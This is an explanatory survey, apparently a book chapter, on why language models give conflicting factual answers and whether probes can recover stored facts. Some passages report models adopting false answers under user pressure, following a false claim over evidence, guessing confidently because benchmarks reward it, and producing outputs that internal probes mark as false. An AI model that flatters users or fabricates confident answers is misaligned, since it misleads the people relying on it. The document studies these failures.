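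The experiment also shows how easily researchers can overestimate a model's preference for truth. If they compare the correct solution only with the one wrong solution in the corpus, the 86-million-parameter model appears to give the correct solution 77.6% instead of 59%. The model can't predict which random error will appear, so it spreads probability over many errors, and each one gets much less than the correct solution.

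The probability a pretrained model gives to each of two conflicting answers depends on more than how often each appears in its training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, further trained LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two incompatible sets of details, with five texts for each set, and the two sets were written in different styles. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the badly spelled one in 59.5%.

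The researchers think that models learn which features of a text predict agreement with other texts. To test this, they invented newspapers and varied how often the rest of the data agreed with each one. The model had almost no preference between two newspapers with equal support, but when support was unequal, it favoured the one that agreed with the majority, even about people no other text described. So a model might give Biden more than 0.70 if the thirty documents that name Trump are careless forum posts. The effect is modest, since the less formal version still won about four comparisons in ten.

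### Experiments with designed text

A model can also give inconsistent answers when no text in its training corpus contradicts itself. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "comes before" and "comes after". The relations follow the rules of a ranking, so if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. The models learned from consistent texts, but the degrees of belief the researchers obtained from them were neither coherent nor logically consistent. Further training on texts the models had generated themselves gradually improved both coherence and consistency.

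Betz and Richardson mention voting paradoxes as a potential reason for inconsistency in language models. Suppose three texts rank the same items:

| Text | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three texts put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that matched these frequencies would give each claim a probability of two thirds. These probabilities are coherent, since exactly two of the claims are true in each ranking. But if the model asserts every claim with a probability above one half, it will assert all three, and no ranking satisfies all three. The paradox doesn't explain why the probabilities of Betz and Richardson's models were themselves incoherent, because frequencies over a set of complete rankings are always coherent.

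Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on text that contradicted itself by design. They built the corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata. Many facts appeared sometimes with the true answer and sometimes with a randomly chosen wrong one, but the most probable answer was always the most frequent. The corpus also had sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences stating that a claim "is true" or "is false".

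For comparison, they calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude by counting. If an answer appears n times among N sentences about the same fact, and there are K possible answers, this reasoner gives it a probability of:

(n + 1) / (N + K)

With the invented election corpus and two candidates, this gives Biden a probability of 71/102, or about 0.70. Even ideal reasoning therefore divides the probability between the candidates if it treats every sentence as equally good evidence.

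The model completed sentences correctly for more than 90% of the 100,000 facts, but its probabilities differed from the ideal reasoner's by 0.23 to 0.24 on average. They also broke the rules that connect related sentences, by an average of 0.22 for negations and 0.40 for sentences about what is true or false, where zero is perfect coherence. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the sentences containing "not" and "or" without learning what these words mean. Such a model could give high probability to both a claim and its negation without having seen any text that asserted both. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might have learned the meanings.

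They also found that changing a fact after training can create a conflict. In one example, they briefly retrained the model to give a different university for the writer Grace Stone Coates. It then named the new university but didn't label the same claim as true. Some edits should also have changed the model's answer about a person's occupation, since a person's university makes some occupations more likely than others. In those cases, accuracy on the occupation fell from 97% to 1% because the model kept its old answer.

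### Facts that change or that people dispute

Training text can contain two answers because the world changed, as with pages from 2018 and 2022 that name different US presidents. The model may still give the older answer even when someone asks about a particular year.

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 2,500 questions about stable facts with 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputed ones. They couldn't search the models' training text, so they counted how often people edited a fact in Wikidata, or changed a word in a controversial Wikipedia article and then changed it back. These counts are rough substitutes, since an edit can also correct a mistake.

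They used ten answers per question to measure conflict within a model's memory by semantic entropy, the spread of the answers over different meanings. Their version averages −ln P over the groups of answers without weighting each group by its probability. This gives values between 10 and 19, which aren't comparable with the 0.92 calculated earlier for the election.

The researchers then put a passage into the prompt. It contained either the recorded answer or a rival one, and they counted how often the model changed its answer to match:

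| Model | Stable facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

Passages worked least well for facts that change over time, where users most need to correct a model. This is a problem for systems that keep answers up to date by looking up documents and adding them to the prompt.

Marjanović and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting answers in the models' memory, but their entropy figures only weakly support this. Without a passage, entropy was higher for changing facts than for stable ones in Mistral and Qwen2, but lower in Llama-2. For Llama-2's answers about changing facts, entropy had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far a passage shifted the model's probabilities, whereas the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27. The models also answered only 7% to 13%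 of the questions about stable and changing facts correctly without a passage, so many of the varied answers may have come from missing knowledge rather than conflicting answers in memory.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) separated these two explanations in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training two versions of each of four models. One version learned from biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. The other learned from the same biographies without the contradictory ones.

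A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer is most probable after each layer. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, the predictions became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, they kept becoming more certain in the version without contradictory biographies and became less certain in the other. All four models showed this pattern. The contradictory biographies were the only planned difference between the two versions, so they very likely caused the uncertainty.

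Conflicts about real facts were harder to control. The researchers copied internal activations from the version without contradictions into the version with them. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 21% to 67% of cases with invented people, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 43% of cases with facts from DYNAMICQA. Results from invented biographies may therefore not apply fully to a fact such as who won an election, which appears in many more texts and wordings.

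### Cues in the prompt

A model can reduce its loss by identifying the type of document. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 65 of the 100 election documents are news reports, all of which name Biden. The other 35 come from a forum, where five name Biden and 30 name Trump. A model that distinguishes the two sources can give Biden a probability of nearly 1 in the news reports and 5/35, or 0.14, on the forum. Its average loss drops from 0.611 to about 0.144.

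The best prediction is still 0.70 for Biden if the prompt contains no clue to the source, but 0.86 for Trump if the prompt reads like the forum. The same 100 documents can therefore lead a model to split its probability between the answers under a neutral prompt, and to switch its preferred answer when the prompt resembles some of the documents more than others.

The clue might be a phrase that the forum's members use, or a description of the speaker as someone who attended rallies against the result. It can also be a presupposition. The question "How did Trump pull off his 2020 win?" assumes that he won, and most pages that contain it go on to explain how. A model that continues the text in the most likely way will then give reasons for a victory that never happened, even if it answers "Biden" when asked directly who won.

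Hase and colleagues discuss the view that language models are agent simulators, which represent the beliefs of whichever speaker the context suggests and have none of their own. On this view, two prompts that suggest different speakers should often produce different answers. The researchers say nobody knows how far training a model as an assistant has replaced the many voices in the training text with one.

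Style alone may be a weaker cue than the forum example suggests. Li, Cao and colleagues also tested their model with sentences written like a novel. If the model had matched the style of the prompt to the style of the training text, the details from the novel-style biographies should have become more probable. But the model gave the newspaper version higher probability in 64.8% of these comparisons, about the same as the 63.9% with plain sentences. The model had learned the details from only ten short texts per person, though, and the test didn't involve an implied speaker or a presupposition.

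Some cues also change the answer without selecting any part of the training text. The bank balance that changed GPT-4o's answer about Mount Bartle Frere put the outdated number in the prompt, where the model could repeat it, but gave no hint of a speaker.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

Double acceptance and double rejection can arise without any conflict in the training text if a model tends to favour one reply. Suppose the tendency multiplies the odds of "yes" by a constant c:

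odds of "yes" = c × odds that the claim is true

In an invented example, a model's estimates without the lean are 0.6 that Biden won and 0.4 that Trump won. The lean multiplies the odds of "yes" by c. If c is 3, the probabilities of "yes" rise to 0.82 and 0.67, so the model accepts both claims. If c is one third, the probability of "yes" is 0.33 for "Biden won" and 0.18 for "Biden did not win", so the model rejects both.

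The same lean has little effect on a confident model. Tripling the odds turns estimates of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.997 and 0.03, which are still close to coherent. A constant lean should therefore matter mainly for facts the model is unsure of. This fits the commercial model Jev, which contradicted itself less when it was more confident, but not Qwen3.8-27B, whose yes-probabilities were almost as incoherent when it was confident as when it wasn't.

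*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for a bias toward one answer by asking them the same questions in different forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. The prompts included all the texts, which were legal documents, so the models didn't have to recall a disputed fact.

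People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but these models did not. Here is how often they accepted the first option in 3,394 English questions, where accepting it means replying "yes" to the second and third forms and "no" to the last:

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it valid?" | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
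| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

The models in Braun's study seem to have leaned towards rejecting the option put to them, whether that required a "yes" or a "no". Braun concludes instead that they lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but his counts seem to fit that explanation less well. When the models are asked whether they disagree with the first option, "no" means accepting it, so a lean towards "no" should make them accept it more often than in the neutral form. All five accepted it less often.

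Either tendency could cause double rejection if someone asked separately whether a clause was valid and whether it was void. Neither seems universal. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and GPT-4o rejected the first option less often in German when he changed the neutral question to a yes-or-no question. Ownership bias, which makes models more confident in answers that appear to be their own, can instead cause double acceptance.

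### Missing facts and the reward for guessing

A model may also give several answers because it never learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

No general rule connects people with their birthdays, so a model has to learn each one separately. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must make errors about such facts, even if its training text contains none. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least:

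s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. Facts that appear once matter because, when there are many of them, many more probably don't appear at all.

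Missing facts could explain a split over a village council election, but not one over the 2020 presidential election, whose result appears on a vast number of pages. Even when a fact is missing, a split occurs only if there are few plausible answers. A model with no information about a person's birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%, so no two dates have a substantial share. But if it has the names of the two council candidates and not the result, it should give each candidate about one half.

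Such a model could answer "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. Under the usual scoring, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 50% chance of being right therefore scores half a point on average, and even a guess that is very unlikely to be right scores more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

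Training a model to do well on such tests would encourage it to name one candidate without hedging. If two candidates are almost equally likely, a small change in wording could make the model switch from one confident answer to the other. The model may also state high confidence in whichever answer it has just given, which would produce double acceptance across runs. This argument doesn't measure how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from the way these tests are scored.

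Evidence suggests that models invent more where they know less. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones, and cites several earlier studies in which fabrication was most common for concepts that seldom appear in training text.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same:

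| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory text | Train a second model without the rival documents | The split shrinks or disappears |
| Cue in the prompt | Keep the question but change the implied speaker or remove the presupposition | The favoured answer changes |
| Lean towards one reply | Replace the yes-or-no questions with an open one | The model favours one answer |
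| Missing fact | Add the fact to the training text many times | The model settles on it |
| Reward for guessing | State a penalty for wrong answers | "I don't know" replaces many of the guesses |

Pham and colleagues made the first comparison. Combining their method with that of *The Future of Facts* (2026) could separate the effect of contradictory text from the effect of the question's form. *The Future of Facts* trains models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The training text contains only plain statements. The model is then asked what the cure is, whether the right cure is correct, and whether a wrong cure is correct. If a model named the right cure but said "yes" to both candidates, without having read any text in favour of the wrong one, the form of the question would explain why it accepted both.

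For the last row, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a 50% guess has an expected score of −4. If a model kept guessing under these instructions, the cause could be earlier training or a poor estimate of its chances of being right, so this test is less decisive than the others.

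Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can vary the speaker, the presupposition and the form of the question. They can also ask about invented people to see how the model behaves when there is no fact to recall. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* generates names for these people from the letter patterns of real names and removes any that match existing ones, though some may still have appeared in a model's training text.

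Contradictory text and missing facts are the hardest causes to separate without looking inside the model, since both lead to varied answers. If the training text gives two dates for a politician's birth, the model should mostly repeat those two, but if it gives none, the model should produce many different dates. Counting the different answers doesn't help for an election with only two candidates, because the model would name the same two people in either case.

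## Whether the correct fact is stored when the answers conflict

A model can answer "Trump" when asked who won the 2020 US presidential election and still contain the information that Joe Biden won. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so a user can't delete a fact from them by insisting on the opposite. The prompt changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and the text to predict the next token. When the model answers incorrectly, the correct fact could be missing from the weights, or it could be stored there but not used in the answer.

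To test whether a model stores the correct fact, researchers train probes to read its activations, or they change the prompt and see whether the model then gives the correct answer. They use these indirect methods because nobody can look up a fact in the weights as one would in a database.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers give a model many questions, each followed by a right or a wrong answer, and record the activations from one layer at the end of each answer. For each answer this gives a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The usual probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

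probe score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. One can picture w as a direction in activation space, and the score as how far along it an answer lies.

The probe must be tested on new questions. A probe trained on "Biden won in 2020" labelled as true might have learned the result from the label rather than from the activations. If it also does well on elections that were not in its training data, the activations must contain something that correlates with whether an answer is correct.

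A probe trained to detect truth may be detecting something else. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, cite earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell in which such probes also responded to the length of a sentence and to how common its words were. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cognitive Dissonance* that even if the activations do contain information about truth, the model may not use it.

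Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by shifting its activations along the probe's direction and checking whether its output changes to match. Marks and Tegmark did this with simple statements, and the model became more likely to call false statements true. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a high test score for the probe, though it covers only the statements and models they tried.

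Part of a probe's success also depends little on the particular model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct from either that model's own activations or a different model's. On factual questions where the models disagreed, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of only about 5%. The rest of the probe's success may come from information found in any model's activations, such as how obscure the question is.

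A widely repeated error is especially hard for a probe to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it learned is true. When a false answer came from a strong association in the training text, its activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. The false claim that Trump won in 2020 appears on many web pages, so recalling it could produce activations much like those for a fact.

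### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models hold but don't express. They take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and measure how often the right one gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, meaning that it comes from the model's token probabilities, or internal, meaning that it comes from its activations. If an internal score gives a higher K than every external score, they say that the model has hidden knowledge. (Whether stored information deserves to be called knowledge is a separate question.)

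Here is the measure applied to four answers to the election question, all with invented scores:

| Answer | Answer probability | Yes-probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joe Biden" (right) | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| "Biden" (right) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| "Donald Trump" (wrong) | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| "Trump" (wrong) | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| K | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

Answer probability ranks both right answers above "Trump" but below "Donald Trump". Yes-probability misorders only one pair, ranking "Donald Trump" above "Biden". The probe orders every pair correctly, so its K is a third higher than that of the best external score.

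K depends only on the order of the scores. It is not affected by whether the model accepts both men, as it does by the yes-probabilities in the table, or by whether the probe scores are all below one half, as they are here.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model judge which were right, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The internal score came from a probe they trained mostly on questions the models could answer.

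The probe had a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. These models were therefore better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

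The probe's training should, if anything, have made this result less likely. The researchers trained it on right answers that the model preferred and wrong answers sampled at high temperature. A probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

A probe can get a perfect K even when it scores a right answer only slightly above a wrong one. In the Volvo question, it gave 0.080 to "Volvo", which also counts as right, and 0.065 to "BMW Group", which is wrong. The question had only six candidate answers, two of them right, so a probe that scored them at random would get a perfect K one time in fifteen. Chance may therefore explain some of the 9%, but it can't explain a gap in average K that appeared in all twelve comparisons.

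The definition of K also calls for averaging over different wordings of a question, but the researchers used only one wording per question to save computing time. Their results are therefore evidence about splits, where the correct answer loses to a rival under a single prompt, not about switching. The questions were also obscure. At temperature zero, the models answered only 21% of them correctly, and they would presumably do far better on well-known facts, such as who won a presidential election.

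*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise separates storing a fact from being able to answer questions about it in many equivalent contexts, and concludes that recall is the main bottleneck. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall without a probe. It supplies the first token of the correct answer, checks whether the model completes it, and compares this with what happens after equally likely wrong beginnings. The test wouldn't work for the 2020 election, because "Biden" follows "Joe" whether or not the model has stored the result. It suits questions with many possible answers, where the first token reveals less about the rest.

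### When the output and the probe disagree

Liu and colleagues had earlier given a less dramatic explanation of why probes beat a model's own answers. One of their examples is a model that gave high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe on the same model favoured "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues distinguish three situations:

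- Confabulation: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. They use the word only because others had, and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.
- Heterogeneity: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Only deception, in this sense, suggests that the correct fact was clearly present but didn't reach the output. The researchers found a significant number of such cases in only one of three question sets, and the probe also made many errors on that set. They used only one prompt for each test and think better prompts could have changed the results a lot, especially on that set.

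They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Better calibration can raise accuracy even when no fact is stored. Suppose a model judges twenty claims about who won village elections, of which eight are true and twelve false, and it has no information about any of them. If it gives every claim a 0.80 probability of being true, it gets eight right. A probe that gives every claim a probability of 0.40 classifies them all as false and gets twelve right. The probe is more accurate and better calibrated, even though it can't tell which claims are true.

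The comparison also favours the probe because the probe is trained on labelled examples and the model isn't. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on such examples, it scored 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points higher than the probe on two sets of questions and 1.7 points lower on the third. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's gave better results than the probe alone in four of six cases, so the model's outputs must have contained some information that the probe missed.

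Calibration can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out* in the same way. K compares answers to the same question, so raising or lowering all their scores together leaves it unchanged. The newer result is therefore stronger evidence that the facts are stored, but both studies used fairly small models that are now old.

### A search without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn people's mistakes along with the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the rule that a statement and its negation have probabilities that sum to one. Their method is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), and it works as follows:

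1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe to make the following loss as small as possible, where p⁺ is its score for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its score for the "No" version:

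loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that don't sum to one. By itself it would be satisfied by 0.5 and 0.5 for every question, so the second term penalises indecision:

| Invented scores for "Did Biden win in 2020?" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 0.90, "No" 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| "Yes" 0.50, "No" 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Yes" 0.95, "No" 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
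| "Yes" 0.05, "No" 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can sort claims into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the method by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, and described a way to identify the true group using compound statements.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for any bias towards one reply, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of UnifiedQA's prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at 82% to 84%. This is some evidence that the misleading text affected UnifiedQA's answers more than the information in its activations. The text barely changed most of the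 other models' answers.

CCS can't show that a model's own answers are coherent, because it searches for a direction in the activations that gives coherent scores. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump, and CCS turns its activations into scores of 0.95 and 0.05, then coherent scores can be computed from the activations, though the model may never compute them itself.

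The direction might not represent truth either. Schouten and colleagues report two objections from 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that other properties, such as being commonly believed, obey the same rule about negation. In a town where most people think Trump won, "Trump won" is commonly believed and "Trump did not win" is not. They also found that the probes failed on negated versions of the statements. Sebastian Farquhar and others proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss, and showed that unsupervised methods fail when truth isn't the most prominent difference between the statements.

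### Truth directions change with the context

If a model stored a single truth value for each claim and a probe could read it, irrelevant text shouldn't change the probe's score. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. They measured a probe's score for an answer alone and for the same answer after a supporting or contradicting statement, an unrelated statement, or random characters.

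In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on answers without preceding statements gave an average score of 0.50 to answers alone, 0.78 to answers supported by a preceding statement, and 0.24 to answers contradicted by one. Relevant statements should affect the score this way, but random characters moved it 1.04 times as much as relevant statements did, and unrelated statements 0.90 times as much. Including preceding statements in the training data lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large for text that has no bearing on the answer.

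The researchers also moved the activations for the supporting statements backwards along the truth direction. This lowered the scores of the answers those statements supported by at most about ten percentage points. The result suggests that the model uses the direction to some extent when it combines statements, although they measured the effect with that same direction rather than in the model's generated text.

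A conversation can even reverse the direction that separates true from false answers on the topic under discussion. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on basic facts and applied them to Gemma 3 27B during prewritten conversations. They included examples in which the user had told the model to give the opposite of the true answer, so that the probes would track facts rather than whichever answer the model was expected to give.

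In one conversation, the model's lines described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with a claim to be a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the topic higher than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores went back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science fiction story in the prompt had much less effect.

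Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing whatever role the conversation suggests, rather than changing its beliefs. Their evidence comes from a small set of conversations, none about a documented public event. If the result also holds for such events, a long conversation in which the model defends the claim that Trump won the 2020 election could reverse the probe's scores for that election without changing its scores for the capital of France.

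*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured from layer to layer. A strong preference for the correct answer emerged in the later layers when the prompt contained no user opinion, but never when it contained a wrong one. This is some evidence against the idea that the model first works out the correct answer and then suppresses it to suit the conversation.

However, a changed probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the information is gone. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how much added context changes the direction and length of the vector between the model's representations of true and false statements. If the direction changes, a probe trained on the old direction can give wrong readings even though true and false statements are still easy to tell apart.

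These findings are hard to explain if the activations hold a single estimate of whether a statement is true, which each prompt only reveals or hides. It seems more likely that the model computes a new estimate for each context from weights that don't change. A probe measures only that estimate, so its score for "Trump won" after an hour of argument is poor evidence of what the weights contain.

### Bringing back a displaced answer

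The other approach is to displace a correct answer on purpose and then try to recover it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested each model on 1,500 factual questions and kept those it answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then sent up to four messages insisting on a particular wrong answer, first contradicting the model, then asserting the error confidently, repeating it and finally appealing to authority. Once the model adopted the error, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several different ways.

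The last three columns give the share of adopted errors after which the model answered correctly again:

| Model | Adopted the error | Same conversation | New conversation | Same conversation, new wording after five neutral exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90% | 54% | 95% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 83% | 93% | 97% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96% | 11% | 78% | 51% |
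| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 8% | 89% | 39% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 91% | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 93% | 100% | 87% | 95% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 52% | 83% | 91% | 76% |

R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and the larger Llama adopted errors about equally often. When asked again, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B answered correctly every time, while the larger Llama almost never did until a new conversation started. The models adopted 1,010 errors in all, and the correct answer returned in at least one follow-up test for all but 14 of them. For another 33, the model gave the correct answer only when choosing from a list, which can happen by luck.

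The new conversations are the best evidence that the facts were still stored, because the model's answers there had to come from its weights. In the old conversations, the model could have copied its first, correct answer from the text. But the researchers had selected facts that each model could already recall in two wordings, so the high recovery rates don't apply to facts that a model recalls only occasionally.

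The prompts for the old and new conversations also differed in wording. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took 46 errors by the larger Llama and ended every version of the conversation with the same question:

| What came before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 of 46 |
| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| Only the first question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
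| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

The false claims kept the model from stating a fact that it could otherwise produce. The same comparison showed no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which had mostly recovered anyway. Six larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters, adopted 87 errors in total. They then answered correctly 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

Telling a model to ignore earlier messages is less reliable than deleting them. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined five combinations of model and question set in which pressure had a large lasting effect. After an instruction to start afresh, the gap between the model's answers and those given without pressure was 0.462. Deleting the strongest message left a gap of 0.408, and deleting the two strongest left 0.278. The gap came close to zero only when every message with pressure was removed.

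In another test by Dutta and colleagues, the models also returned to the correct answer in 108 of 115 cases when the user stated it. This is weak evidence that they had stored the answer, because the prompt contained it. When the user instead repeated the false claim and attached verified evidence against it, the models answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases. They seem to have followed the claim more than the evidence.

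How often models adopted an error under pressure depended heavily on the wording. When contradicted in twelve other ways, models adopted errors 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average than with the researchers' standard wording. Dutta and colleagues say they studied only answers, not how a model stores facts.

### Whether one stored fact can produce conflicting answers

Switching is the easiest conflict to explain with a single stored fact. The weights are the same under both prompts, and the larger Llama gave the correct answer again once the false claims were removed. But a model that had learned both answers, one from news reports and the other from a forum, could also switch. A neutral prompt can help tell these cases apart. With one stored fact, the model should return to Biden under almost any neutral wording, whereas with two stored answers it may remain split between them.

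A model may also accept both answers while storing only one fact. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump, it still ranks Biden first, and a bias towards "yes" is enough to raise the Trump probability above one half. If both probabilities were 0.8, they would not show which answer the model had stored, and a researcher would have to ask an open question or examine the activations.

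A split is harder to explain this way, because both answers come from one prompt, which may contain no misleading context. Gemma's answers about the Volvo bus suggest that the explanation can still hold, since the correct answer ranked first inside the model but the model almost never gave it. But Pham and colleagues deliberately trained models on contradictory biographies, so those models had learned two answers. If a model gives Biden 0.55 and Trump 0.40 (invented numbers), it may have stored one fact that it recalls poorly, or both answers with unequal support. A probe that ranks Biden first can't distinguish these cases, because a model with two stored answers would also favour one of them.

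## Whether such a model believes either answer

People rarely put numbers on each other's opinions. They just say, for example, that a voter believes Biden won in 2020 or that she doesn't. To describe a language model's beliefs this way, we need a rule that turns credences into beliefs. We will assume for now that the model's probabilities are credences.

### A threshold for belief

The simplest rule is the Lockean thesis, which takes its name from the philosopher John Locke. On this view, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold t:

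S believes p if and only if cr(p) > t

Defenders disagree about the threshold but usually put it at one half or higher. With a lower one, a person could believe that a fair coin will land heads and also that it will land tails. Here is what the thesis implies for two invented cases:

| Credences | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Split: Biden 0.55, Trump 0.40 | Believes that Biden won | Believes neither |
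| Double acceptance: Biden 0.9, Trump 0.7 | Believes that Biden won and that Trump won | Believes that Biden won |

With a threshold of 0.8, the split model has no belief about which of the two men won, but it believes that one of them did, since 0.55 and 0.40 add up to 0.95. That seems a fair description of someone who is unsure.

In cases of double acceptance, a threshold of 0.5 gives the model two contradictory beliefs, which coherent credences could never do. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes one of them, but the model then believes that Biden won while giving 0.7 probability to a claim that implies he lost. If it gave that claim 0.85 instead, it would hold both beliefs again.

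### Lotteries and prefaces

Inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A player's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so by the Lockean thesis she believes of every ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true, yet her credences are coherent.

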